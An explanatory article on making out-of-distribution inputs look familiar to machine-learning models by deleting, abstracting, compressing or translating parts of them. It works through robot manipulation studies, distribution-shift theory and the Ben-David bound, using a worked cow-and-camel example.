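# Removing or simplifying parts of an input to keep a model within its training distribution

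## What it means to make an unfamiliar input look familiar

A machine-learning model is most reliable on inputs that resemble its training data. When a deployed model receives an unfamiliar input, its operators can change either the model or the input. They can delete part of the input, replace its detail with a simpler description, compress it, or convert it into a form the model handled in training. Roboticists edit camera images in this way to keep a robot arm working on a cluttered table, and researchers use versions of the idea in text classification and in defences against attackers. These edits sometimes remove information the model needs.

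Benjamin Plaut's research agenda *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a robot that learned to make coffee on surfaces that held only mugs and ingredients, and is then used on a counter with a vase on it. Plaut points out that the robot can't tell from its training data whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral, because all three are consistent with that data. Now suppose an engineer adds a filter that paints over any object absent from the training images. The counter looks bare to the robot, so its controller works as smoothly as it did in training, and the arm swings through the spot where the vase stands. If the new object were a patterned tablecloth, the same filter would do no harm, because the right path to the mug is the same on any cloth that doesn't snag.

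Both parts of the example have counterparts on real robots. Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2025), in *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*, tested several vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The task was to put one object in a bin, exactly as in training. Scattering coloured papers on the table typically lowered the unmodified models' success rates by 10 to 15 percentage points, and a new tablecloth lowered them by a further 5 to 15.

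*Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that had to carry a green pepper from a cutting board to a pan. Before each movement, a world model, a network that predicts the images a planned movement would produce, generated a preview, and a second model checked the preview for collisions. The world model had no pressure cookers in its training data, so the one in the scene warped or vanished in the previews, and the second model approved a plan that would have hit it. The remedy was to paint such objects out on purpose, run the prediction on the cleaned image, and then paste them back into every predicted frame at the right depth, so that a path through the cooker showed up as a collision. This let the world model work on an image without the cooker while keeping the cooker in the frames used for the safety check. Success rose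 from 20% to 70% and collisions fell from 40% to 10%, though these figures are rough because each method had only ten trials.

### The basic terms

X is the input and Y is the correct output, which may be a label or, for a robot, a movement. The training distribution is the probability distribution that the training inputs came from. Distribution shift is any difference between the inputs or labels in use and those in training. A domain is a source of data with its own distribution, such as a camera, a simulator or a hospital. Plaut cites a 2018 finding by Zech and colleagues that networks trained on one hospital's X-rays to detect pneumonia did worse on X-rays from other hospitals than on new ones from the original hospital.

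A nuisance is a part of the input that varies without bearing on the right answer. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) defines a variable N as a nuisance for the answer Y if N affects the input X but I(Y;N) = 0, where the mutual information I(Y;N) is the average number of bits by which knowing N reduces uncertainty about Y. Task-relevant information is the information in the input that helps determine Y. A representation is the encoding Z that a model computes from X and uses to predict Y, and it can contain nuisances as well as task-relevant information. *CLAP* (2026) tested robot models under a patterned tablecloth, altered lighting and novel objects, and reports an average success rate of 70.0% for its own method and 16.7% for UniVLA. UniVLA was trained partly by reconstructing images, which probably forces background detail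 into the encoding.

If Z is computed from an input X alone, it can't contain more information about the right answer Y than X does, so I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y). The same limit applies to an edited image. At best, editing puts the existing evidence in a form that an imperfect model can use.

Whether something is a nuisance depends on the task. A vase that a robot arm must steer around to reach a mug is a nuisance when the task is to identify the mug, but not when it is to plan the arm's path. In *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024) paint distracting objects out of a robot's view. They chose only distractors that left the arm's required path unchanged, which rules out objects like the vase.

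The loss can be put in bits. *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026) considers a robot that receives only the foreground F of each image. If the nuisance is independent of the true state of the scene, the foreground carries no trace of it, and the information that remains about the right action is

I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − η, with η = H(Y|F).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right action before the model receives an image, and η is the uncertainty left once the foreground is known. Suppose an arm is reaching for a mug on a counter, a vase blocks the direct path half the time, and the only decision is whether to reach straight or go around. H(Y) is then one bit. If the foreground includes the mug and the arm but not the vase, η is also one bit, so the edited image gives no information about the decision. If the edit removes the tablecloth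 but keeps the vase, η is zero and the edited image gives all the information needed for the decision.

Image classifiers show a similar asymmetry. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) compares blanking image regions that contain evidence for the intended task with blanking regions that contain shortcuts. Shortcuts are cues that happen to accompany a label in the training data but may not elsewhere. Blanking task regions consistently lowered accuracy, while blanking shortcut regions did much less harm and often left accuracy the same or better.

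### Three kinds of shift

Editing the input suits some distribution shifts much better than others. It is most promising for covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs P(X) changes while the relation P(Y|X) between inputs and answers stays fixed. In the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) illustrate covariate shift with training photographs of dogs on grass and a later photograph of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. Removing the coat and the background brings the later photograph closer to the training data, and the correct answer is still "dog".

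Label shift is a change in how often each answer occurs, P(Y), while the distribution of inputs for each answer, P(X|Y), stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a pneumonia detector trained in August on X-rays from a group of patients, 0.1% of whom were ill. In January it flags 5% of patients. Sick patients' X-rays look the same as before, so there is nothing in the image to remove, but the detector's base rate is out of date. Suppose a certain shadow is 100 times as common in patients with pneumonia as in others. By Bayes' rule, that shadow implies a 9% chance of pneumonia when one patient in a thousand is ill, and an 84% chance when one in twenty is. Lipton and colleagues therefore estimate the new label frequencies from the detector's known pattern of errors and its outputs on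 the new patients, then reweight the training examples to match.

Concept shift, which Tamang and colleagues also call semantic shift, is a change in P(Y|X). They count the arrival of new classes as concept shift, such as when a classifier that only has the classes dog and cat is shown a fox. Editing the fox to look like a dog produces a confident wrong answer. Lipton's label shift also meets the survey's formal definition of concept shift, because a change in how common a label is can change P(Y|X), as when an epidemic raises the probability of pneumonia given a cough.

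The vase fits none of them neatly. No training scene contained a vase, so the training data define no P(Y|X) for such scenes with which to compare the new situation. The judgement that a vase matters and a cloth does not must come from the task instruction, a designer, or another model with wider training.

### Four operations

Redaction deletes, blanks or paints over chosen parts of the input. *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (Song, Kodagoda and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the images given to a robot controller. When the instruction is to put a spoon on a towel, the method protects the spoon, the towel and the robot arm, finds likely sources of confusion such as forks and spatulas, and paints over them with background texture before the image reaches the controller.

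Abstraction replaces raw detail with a simpler description. A depth map, for instance, records how far away each point is and discards colour and texture. For the coffee robot, this would have an advantage over painting things out, because the patterned tablecloth would look like part of the flat counter while the vase would still be visible as a shape.

Compression, such as by a narrow or noisy layer inside a network, limits how much information about the input gets through without anyone having to specify what to remove. Achille and Soatto prove that if an encoding Z of the input X keeps all the information about the label Y, then I(Z;N) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(X;Y) for any nuisance N, where I is mutual information and a nuisance is anything that affects the input but is independent of the label. For example, if the input holds 3 bits about the label, an encoding that keeps those 3 bits and has 10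 bits about the input in total can hold at most 7 bits about a nuisance. Reducing the total to 4 bits lowers that limit to 1. However, which bits are worth keeping depends on the training labels, and nothing in the coffee robot's training rewarded keeping any about a vase.

Translation changes the form of an input while keeping its content. For example, Hancock and colleagues applied a warm colour filter to their camera images so that their laboratory would look more like the environments their robot model was trained in.

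One system may use several of these methods. Vo and colleagues first redact everything irrelevant to the instruction, then convert what remains into a depth map. A system can also change the scene instead of the image. *StageCraft* (2026) describes a module that identifies objects likely to make a robot fail and has them moved before the main task begins. Once the vase is on a shelf, an image of the bare counter is both familiar to the model and accurate.

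### Changing inputs only in use, or in training as well

If engineers edit inputs only when the model is in use, the edited inputs must look like the raw data it was trained on. If they also edit the training data, inputs edited in use need only look like the edited training inputs. For example, if a photograph of a mug on a counter is edited so that everything but the mug is flat grey, the result doesn't look like an ordinary photograph. This is a serious problem for a model trained on ordinary photographs, but not for one trained on photographs edited the same way.

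Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe an image classifier that correctly reported a tumour on a brain scan. When they blacked out patches irrelevant to the diagnosis, it changed its answer to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Masking systematically pushed predictions towards "healthy". Retraining on masked scans is one fix. Sridhar and colleagues propose another that takes less computation, a small linear correction fitted to the model's outputs so that its answers on masked inputs match its answers on whole ones. For a two-class problem, the correction has six adjustable numbers, and it needs no access to the model's internals.

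The material used to fill the gap matters for the same reason. On the spoon task, with 18 confusable objects on the table, Song and colleagues raised success from 43.0% to 77.5% by filling the erased areas with realistic texture, but only to 56.5% with a flat average colour. On a second task, putting a carrot on a plate, their edit consistently made results worse. They suspect that the model's training scenes were full of objects, which would make a cleared table less familiar. Similarly, Hancock and colleagues restored their robot's usual 67% success rate by painting out only the objects that measurably disturbed its movements, but not by painting out every irrelevant object. An edit applied only when the model is used, not in training, therefore has to make the image more familiar, which simplifying it doesn't always do.

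Vo and colleagues edited the images in both training and use. They fine-tuned their controllers on 2,000 demonstrations, each with a single object on a clear table, after passing every image through the same masking and depth conversion that the robot would use later. With seven distracting objects on the table, these controllers still succeeded about 80% of the time, while models fine-tuned on raw images succeeded less than 10% of the time. Because the comparison models used no editing at all, the result does not isolate the contribution of retraining on edited images. Editing in both phases also does not guarantee that the inputs will match. The masks were nearly faultless on the clean training scenes, but in dense clutter the masking tool sometimes merged neighbouring objects, so the controller received edited images unlike those it had learned from.

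The choice between retraining a model and editing its inputs often depends on access. Retraining requires suitable data and the ability to change the model's weights, whereas one can edit inputs before they reach almost any model, including one that a company rents out over the internet.

Three alternatives leave the deployed model's input unchanged. Developers can broaden the training data. *Improving Robotic Manipulation Robustness via NICE Scene Surgery* (2025) does this by removing, retexturing and replacing distractors in the demonstrations, and *Generalizing to Unseen Disaster Events* (2025) does it for text by randomly masking suspect words during training. Plaut objects that no training set can cover every situation in a changing world. Developers can also adapt the model by training it further on data from the new domain, with or without labels. Or they can have the system abstain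 when it detects an unfamiliar input, and either ask a person for help or fall back on a safe action.

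## Deciding whether removing information can help

An edit can bring deployment inputs closer to the training inputs, but it can also destroy evidence about the right answer. The data processing inequality, a result from information theory, limits both effects.

One form of it is the limit given earlier, I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y), where Z = g(X) is now the input after an edit g. Any information about the answer that the edit removes is the price of editing. The inequality also has a form for pairs of distributions. Write P for the distribution of training inputs, Q for the distribution of deployment inputs, and P_g and Q_g for the same inputs after editing. Then

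TV(P_g, Q_g) ≤ TV(P, Q),

where TV is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives the inequality for a whole family of such measures, the f-divergences. For total variation the proof is short. Any event that concerns the edited image, such as "the edited image is mostly dark", is also an event that concerns the original, namely that it is one of the images the edit turns dark. Editing therefore adds no new events on which the two distributions could differ. The rule also covers edits that add random noise, as *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy* (2023) sets out, provided the same random rule applies to both sets of inputs.

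Editing can help by reducing this distance, because the distance limits how much worse a model can get in deployment. If P(Y|X) is the same in training and deployment, the model's chance of error on any given input is also the same in both. That chance lies between 0 and 1, so its average can differ between P and Q by at most TV(P,Q). For example, if the distance is 0.1, a model that errs on 5% of training inputs will err on at most 15% of deployment inputs.

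Removing information can do less harm in practice than the data processing inequality suggests. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove that editing the input can't improve an ideal classifier, one that knows the true probabilities. They also prove, for a simple two-class problem, that for any finite number of training examples, some edit improves the trained classifier, even with no distribution shift. Each class in their proof is a cloud of points, and the classifier assigns a new point to the nearer of two centres estimated from the training data. The edit discards dimensions in which the classes don't differ, which removes some of the error in the estimated centres. With 1,000 training examples per class and true centres 1.5 standard deviations apart, their formula gives an error rate of about 33% in 2,000 dimensions and 29% after a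 cut to 1,000. The ideal classifier's error rate is 23% in both cases. The benefit shrinks towards zero as the training set grows.

Mutual information also doesn't account for limits on computing power. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues that a deterministic transformation can create usable information for an observer with limited computation. For example, unscrambling an image doesn't increase I(X;Y), but it may let a small network predict the label.

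### Editing only the deployment inputs

The limit on divergence holds only if engineers apply the same edit to both the training and deployment inputs. If they edit only the deployment inputs, the relevant distance is TV(P, Q_g), and the inequality doesn't prevent it from rising. For example, with no shift, P = Q and the distance is 0. If engineers then grey out the background of every deployment image, and no training image has a grey background, the distance rises to 1, its maximum.

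Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a network can lose when pixels are removed. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a constant average colour. A standard network trained and tested on the untouched images scored 76.68%. On the altered test images, a network trained on altered images scored 63.53%, and one trained on untouched images scored 0.5%. The missing pixels therefore lowered accuracy by about 13 percentage points, and the unfamiliar look of the altered images lowered it by another 63.

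The accuracy lost by deleting 90% of an image depends on which pixels are deleted, so the 13-point loss does not apply generally. Scattered deletions leave most of the content recoverable because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared deleting scattered pixels with deleting a single random rectangle from photographs of birds, retraining the network each time. With 90% of the area deleted, accuracy was 62% for scattered pixels and 5% for the rectangle. Deleting a rectangle covering only 10% of the image lowered accuracy slightly more than deleting scattered pixels covering 70%.

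If you edit only the deployment inputs, the inequality applies only when the same edit would leave the training inputs unchanged. Then P_g = P, so the distance can't rise. The coffee robot's filter meets this condition because it paints over only objects that never appear in the training images. The filter therefore can't make the counter look less familiar, though it still removes the vase from the image.

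### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has to tell cows from camels, with equal numbers of each, using two clues: the animal's shape and the background. The shape indicates the right label 90% of the time, in both training and deployment. The background, grass for cows and sand for camels, indicates the right label 95% of the time in training but only 30% in deployment. The two clues are independent given the label.

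The choice of clue affects the prediction only when the shape and background disagree, which happens in 14% of training images. The background is right and the shape wrong in 9.5% of training images, and the reverse is true in 4.5%, so the best predictor on the training data always uses the background. It scores 95% in training and 30% in deployment. If engineers remove the background from every image and retrain, the classifier can only use the shape, and it scores 90% in both training and deployment.

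In both training and deployment, half the shapes are cow-like and half the backgrounds are grass. The only difference is that the two clues agree less often in deployment. They agree in 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86% of training images and in 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 34% of deployment images. The total variation distance is therefore 0.86 − 0.34 = 0.52, and removing the background reduces it to 0.

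Removing the background lowers the training images' information about the label from about 0.83 to 0.53 bits. In deployment, the information drops only from 0.57 to 0.53 bits, because a background that is wrong 70% of the time adds little information, even for a model that has learned that it is usually wrong.

Real deployments usually mix ordinary inputs with shifted ones. Let L be the accuracy lost by removal on ordinary inputs and G the accuracy gained on shifted ones. Removal pays when the shifted share of inputs exceeds

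L / (L + G).

Here L is 95 − 90 = 5 percentage points and G is 90 − 30 = 60, so removal helps overall once more than about 7.7% of inputs are shifted. This threshold is low because the shape alone is nearly as good a guide as the background was in training.

The result is very different if the shape matches the label only 60% of the time. The best training predictor still follows the background and scores 95% and 30%, but a classifier without the background now scores 60%. L rises to 35 points, G falls to 30, and the threshold is about 54%. Removing the background would leave the training images with only 0.03 of their original 0.72 bits of information about the label.

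These thresholds give all errors equal weight. If an error on a shifted input is ten times as harmful as one on an ordinary input, G is multiplied by ten and the thresholds drop to about 0.8% and 10%. An engineer can measure L on held-out training data, but G is harder to measure because it requires labelled examples of the shifted inputs.

### Removing the wrong part

In this example, both P(X) and P(Y|X) change between training and deployment, so this is not a pure covariate shift. When shape and background disagree, the background matches the label 68% of the time in training and 5% of the time in deployment. Removing the background works because the relation between shape and label is stable.

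Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, separate the two kinds of change. Let T record whether an example comes from training or deployment. Then

I(X,Y;T) = I(X;T) + I(Y;T|X).

The left side is the total shift, the number of bits of information that an input and its label together give about where they came from. I(X;T) is the covariate shift, and I(Y;T|X) is the concept shift. In the cows and camels example, with equal numbers of training and deployment images, the total shift is 0.37 bits, of which 0.22 are covariate shift and 0.15 are concept shift. Removing the background reduces both terms to zero.

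Suppose the engineer removes the shape and keeps the background. Grass and sand are equally common in training and deployment, so the covariate shift again falls to zero, as does the total variation distance. But the concept shift rises from 0.15 to 0.37 bits, and the classifier still scores 95% in training and 30% in deployment. Checking whether the edited training and deployment inputs look alike therefore can't distinguish this deletion from the useful one.

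Federici and colleagues show that when concept shift is present, a model that fits the training labels perfectly must make errors in deployment. They conclude that discarding information is necessary to reduce this error but not sufficient, because it also matters which information is discarded. This is a problem for methods such as the information bottleneck that limit only the total amount retained.

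Federici and colleagues also split the deployment error into the information lost in the edit and the mismatch between the labels the model predicts from the edited input and the labels that actually go with it. They measure error as the average divergence between the true label probabilities and the model's. In the cows and camels example, a model that has learned the training probabilities exactly and keeps both clues loses no information, but has a mismatch of about 1.15 bits in deployment. Removing the background loses 0.04 bits of information and eliminates the mismatch. Their experiments on images of coloured digits gave a similar result. Colour was a strong clue in training but misleading in the test, and predictors that used only the digit had a lower test loss than those that used the whole picture.

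### The Ben-David bound

The best-known account of these trade-offs is a bound on deployment error from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(P,Q) + λ.

h is the predictor in use, and ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are its error rates in training and deployment. The divergence term, ½ d(P,Q), is the largest change between training and deployment in how often any two available predictors disagree. It is never larger than the total variation distance. The last term, λ, is the best joint error, meaning the lowest sum of training and deployment error that any single available predictor could reach.

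The bound follows from comparing h with that best joint predictor, h*. In deployment, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most ½ d(P,Q) higher in deployment than in training, and in training they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The deployment error of h is therefore at most its training error plus ½ d(P,Q) plus λ, the sum of h*'s errors in training and deployment.

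Engineers can estimate the divergence without deployment labels by training a classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs. The worse the classifier does, the smaller the divergence. Engineers cannot reliably estimate total variation from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, which is one reason Ben-David and colleagues introduced the narrower measure.

The cow-and-camel example is small enough that we can calculate every term while allowing all possible predictors. In this version, shape indicates the correct animal 90% of the time.

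| Clues kept | Training error | Divergence term | Best joint error λ | Bound | Actual deployment error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Shape only | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Background only | 0.05 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Without deployment labels, an engineer can measure only the training error and the divergence. By those two measures, keeping only the background is the best of the three options, because it has the lowest training error and zero divergence. The damage appears only in λ, which the engineer can't measure.

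Removing information can raise λ but never lower it. Any rule that works on edited images can also be used with the originals, by making the edit first. Editing therefore shrinks the set of possible predictors, so the best predictor for edited images can't beat the best one for the originals. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) states the trade-off for learned representations, which can't raise divergence but can't lower λ either. It also proves that matching the two domains can leave a model that fails completely in deployment. *Robust Domain Adaptation* (Bouvier, Very and colleagues, 2020) concludes that nobody can guarantee in practice that the benefit will exceed the loss, because λ depends on deployment labels.

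The bound is only an upper limit on the error, so relying on it can also lead to the wrong decision. When the shape indicates the correct label only 60% of the time, removing the background raises λ from 0.75 to 0.80 and the whole bound from 0.93 to 1.20, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. Yet on fully shifted inputs, removing the background cuts the actual error from 70% to 40%.

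An experiment on text shows the trade-off with real data. In the earlier paper *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues adapted a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on from financial news to biomedical abstracts. The original input had about three million yes-or-no features, and a simple classifier could tell the two kinds of text apart almost perfectly. Randomly compressing the features into 200 numbers cut the estimated divergence from 1.796 to 0.223, on a scale that runs to 2, but raised the labelling error on the biomedical text from 25.3% to 56.1%. Another compression to 200 numbers grouped words by how they occurred alongside features common in both kinds of text. Its divergence was similar, 0.211, but its error was only 21.6%, lower than with the full input. The random compression also fitted the training labels badly, so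 its failure was visible in advance, but λ may rise without any such sign.

### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the question

Suppose an engineer collects unlabelled deployment images of cows and camels and finds that shape and background now agree only 34% of the time. The background may have become unreliable, as in the original example. But agreement would also be 34% if the background still matched the label 95% of the time and the shape's match had dropped from 90% to 32%, for example because the new animals are young and have unfamiliar outlines. The unlabelled images have exactly the same distribution in both cases. Removing the background raises accuracy from 30% to 90% in the first case but lowers it from 95% to 32% in the second.

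A few labels would probably be enough to tell whether the background or the shape has failed as a clue. Among images where the two clues disagree, the shape is right about 95% of the time if the background has failed and about 2% of the time if the shape has failed.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) considers learning algorithms that have labelled training data but only unlabelled deployment data. It proves that none of them is guaranteed to succeed, even when the inputs in the two domains are similar and P(Y|X) is unchanged, unless some available predictor also does well in both domains. The paper also examines reweighting, a common alternative to editing that gives more weight to the training examples that resemble deployment inputs. Reweighting can greatly improve the result on one task and badly damage it on another, even when the two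 tasks look identical in the data the learner has.

Unlabelled inputs alone therefore cannot justify removing a part. In *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022) consider the case where the best guess for each input is the same in every domain. They also assume unlimited training data and that the same set of best guesses occurs in every domain. A representation then guarantees the best possible deployment performance if and only if it keeps enough information to predict the label as well as the full input does, and the set of values it can take is the same in every domain. The second condition is weaker than zero divergence because the values need not be equally common in every domain.

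For the coffee robot, painting out either the vase or the tablecloth leaves a bare counter, so the set of possible images matches the set in training. But of the two edits, only painting out the vase removes information the robot needs, and no later training can recover it.

In the cow-and-camel example, all four combinations of shape and background occur in both training and deployment, so the raw images already take the same set of values in each. But the assumption of a stable best guess fails, because the best guess for a cow shape on sand is "camel" in training and "cow" in deployment. Removing the background restores the assumption, but an engineer has to know that the background is the unstable clue.

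Ruan and colleagues prove that this kind of knowledge is necessary. If a representation is chosen from the training domain alone, then for every deployment domain outside the range of the training data where it beats a constant, which discards the input entirely, there are many where it does worse. The missing knowledge can come from deployment labels, or from pairs of inputs and simpler descriptions that keep the answer but leave out the domain. Captions are one example, since they tend to be similar for a photograph and a sketch of the same dog.

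## Redaction: choosing what to delete and what to put in its place

Because unlabelled inputs can't show which part is safe to delete, redaction depends on a separate judgement of relevance. It takes five steps:

1. List the parts that could go, such as objects in an image, sensors on a robot or sentences in a prompt.
2. Judge which of them have no bearing on the task.
3. Test which of those irrelevant parts affect the model's output.
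4. Choose a replacement for each part that will go.
5. Run the model on the edited input and check the result.

### BYOVLA step by step

Hancock and colleagues follow most of this procedure in BYOVLA (Bring Your Own VLA), a program that sits between the camera and the robot's vision-language-action (VLA) model. It only needs to run the model on altered images, so it works without access to the model's weights.

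At the start of a task, BYOVLA sends the first camera image, the instruction and five worked examples to GPT-4o, a model that takes both images and text. GPT-4o returns a list of irrelevant objects and a list of irrelevant backgrounds. When the task was to place a carrot on a yellow plate, one reply listed an orange, a blue mat, a spatula, a donut and a cup. A segmentation model then finds the pixels belonging to each listed item.

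Next comes the sensitivity test. BYOVLA blurs one listed object at a time, or adds random noise to one background region, and runs the robot model on both the original image and the altered one. Its measure of sensitivity to a region r is

Δ(r) = average of ‖a − ã‖,

where a is a gripper movement that the model plans from the original image and ã is the corresponding movement from the altered image. The average covers the next few movements and, for a model whose output is partly random, five repeated samples. BYOVLA edits an object only if Δ(r) reaches 2 mm, and a background only if it reaches 1 mm. To set the object threshold, Hancock and colleagues computed Δ for irrelevant objects in 60 scenes from BridgeData V2, a collection of robot demonstrations, and took the value that a quarter of the objects exceeded, about 5 mm. They lowered it to 2 mm after a few trials in their own toy kitchen.

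BYOVLA uses an inpainting model to erase each object over the threshold and fill the gap with plausible background. It paints background regions a random neutral colour and, for these regions only, repeats the sensitivity test and repaints until Δ falls below the threshold.

Hancock and colleagues tested BYOVLA on a real arm with two robot models. Octo put a carrot on a plate in 67% of trials without distractions. Adding five stray objects cut that rate by 40 percentage points, and BYOVLA restored it, with 30 trials per method. With a yellow tiled background instead, BYOVLA raised Octo's success rate by about 25 points. OpenVLA, which is about 75 times larger than Octo, always put an eggplant in a pot when the stove was clear, but its success rate fell 40 points with distractions. BYOVLA recovered 20 to 25 of those points. The tiled background and OpenVLA tests used only 15 trials per method,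 so gains of this size can easily arise by chance. GPT-4o often failed to identify the silver lids on the stove as distractions, so they stayed in OpenVLA's images.

The query to GPT-4o takes under three seconds and costs less than a cent. The remaining steps take about two seconds per image with Octo, which otherwise runs 13 times a second. Hancock and colleagues therefore ran the sensitivity test only at the start of each trial. Repeating it throughout the trial brought no further benefit, probably because only the robot and what it was carrying moved.

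Song and colleagues save time in a similar way. Their method spends 4.9 seconds building a clean background from the first image. Reusing that background lengthens each later step from 317 to 421 milliseconds. But the stored background goes out of date if an object moves, and a person's hand that entered an erased area would presumably stay hidden from the robot model.

### Why deleting everything irrelevant can do worse

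Without the sensitivity test, BYOVLA paints out everything on GPT-4o's list, and this did not restore Octo's usual success rate. In one illustrated pair of trials, the full method erased a towel, an orange and a donut, and the robot moved the carrot to the plate. The version without the test also erased a knife and a cup, and the robot failed.

Hancock and colleagues think the likely cause is Octo's training data, much of which came from BridgeData V2, whose scenes contain stray objects. Song and colleagues suspect the same cause in their carrot task. Erasing an object that doesn't affect the robot's movements also brings little benefit, while every inpainted patch may contain visible flaws. With OpenVLA, both versions helped by similar amounts. BridgeData V2 supplied only about a sixth of OpenVLA's training data, which fits the training-data explanation, but there were too few trials to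 confirm it.

A sensitivity test can't replace the judgement of relevance. It detects that the movements changed, not that they became worse. Blurring a vase may change an arm's path precisely because the arm was correctly steering around it. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActGaze*, use a test that does separate the two cases. For a region S of the image, they compute

r(S) = L(image with S hidden or blurred) − L(original image),

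where L is the error in predicting a human demonstrator's movement. A large positive value means that the region helps the model choose the right movement. The test needs demonstrations, so Zhu and colleagues use it in training, to direct the model's attention to useful regions, and leave the image intact in deployment. Average success on four precision tasks, such as plugging in a connector, rose from 77.0% to 91.5%. Because blurring also makes an image less familiar, they rank regions against one another instead of relying on the raw increase in error.

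*StageCraft*, which moves real objects out of the way, chooses what to remove by measuring success directly. It runs trials with different sets of objects on the table and keeps the sets with the highest success rate. In a new scene, it finds the largest of those sets that is already present and removes everything else, including any object it has never tested. This raised the success rate by an average of 40 percentage points on three real tasks and took about 200 seconds each time.

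Redaction can also delete something relevant by mistake. Song and colleagues' segmentation model sometimes labels a spatula as a spoon, so their method scores each object by the model's confidence that it is the target minus the model's confidence that it is a distractor. A spatula that scores 0.6 as a spoon and 0.9 as a spatula gets −0.3 and ranks below the real spoon. Without this and a related check, the method sometimes painted out the real spoon, and success on the spoon task fell from 77.5% to 65.0%. Success fell to 73.0% when the method did not protect the image of the robot's own arm.

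Some instructions also depend on objects that the robot never touches. If there are two cups, removing the vase from the image makes "Pick up the cup beside the vase" ambiguous. *IA-VLA* (2025) rejects inpainting for complex instructions for this reason.

### Deleting a sensor

Redaction can also remove whole sensors. In the REAL-I Challenge at ICRA 2026, a robotics conference, teams trained controllers for a two-armed humanoid robot from a fixed set of demonstrations. Some tasks needed only one arm, but the standard interface included joint positions and commands for both. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *How to Better Train VLAs* that two teams, including the overall winner, NUS-CLEAR, removed the idle arm's sensor readings from the controller's input and that arm's joints from the output.

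The idle arm hardly moved in the demonstrations, so the training data covered only a narrow range of positions for it. If a disturbance or a starting error displaces that arm slightly, the controller receives an unfamiliar input and may send the wrong commands to the working arm. NUS-CLEAR observed in simulation that, with the idle arm's readings included, small displacements could eventually destabilise the whole controller, and in some cases the robot collapsed. Deleting the readings stops such displacements from reaching the controller through them. Wang and colleagues credit the change with more stable behaviour on the real robot, but give no success rates with and without it.

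Deleting these readings removes almost no information about the right movement, because they barely vary in the demonstrations. They also need no replacement, since the teams removed them in training too. However, the controller no longer has a direct measurement of the idle arm's position, so something else has to hold that arm still.

### Why a blank patch is itself unfamiliar

Most image models require a complete grid of pixels, so something has to fill the gap that a deleted object leaves. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared black and grey fillings. They covered more and more of each ImageNet photograph with small squares, in random order, and tested ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. Its accuracy, averaged over every stage from untouched to fully covered, was 18% with black squares and 24% with grey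 ones.

Average accuracy with black squares was higher, at 34%, when the squares that mattered most to the answer were covered first than when the covered squares were scattered. The pattern of the deletions therefore did more damage than the loss of the most informative parts of the picture. The important squares usually lie together, whereas networks of this type tend to label images with scattered black squares "maze" or "crossword".

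A model can also use the outline and colour of a blank patch as evidence. A black patch shaped like sunglasses reveals that sunglasses were there. Filling deleted areas with black also led the network to mistake prairie grouse for black grouse. Inpainting avoids the unnatural colour, but it can undo the deletion. If someone masks a dog's snout, the inpainting model may paint in another snout because that is the most likely content.

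Balasubramanian and Feizi's solution, layer masking, changes how the network processes the image. At each layer it discards the hidden region and extends the visible region slightly past the border, using averages of neighbouring values, so that the network doesn't detect the border as an edge. Average accuracy on the random squares rose to 58% without retraining. Layer masking requires access to the network's internals.

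When only the model's outputs are available, Sridhar and colleagues measure the distortion by comparing how often the model gives each answer on masked and on whole inputs. In their brain scans, the drift towards "healthy" persisted even when they left the central patches, where tumours were most likely, unmasked. The size of the distortion depended strongly on the fraction of the input masked, so they recommend a separate correction for each fraction. A shift in the answers isn't always an error, because an ideal classifier would also choose the most common answer more often as the evidence disappeared.

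### Training with the same placeholder

Another remedy is to train the model on inputs with blank patches. In *Knockout*, Nguyen, Karaman and colleagues (2024) replace randomly chosen parts of the training inputs with a fixed placeholder, then use the same placeholder for missing parts in deployment. About half of the training batches stay complete, so a single network learns to handle both full and partial inputs.

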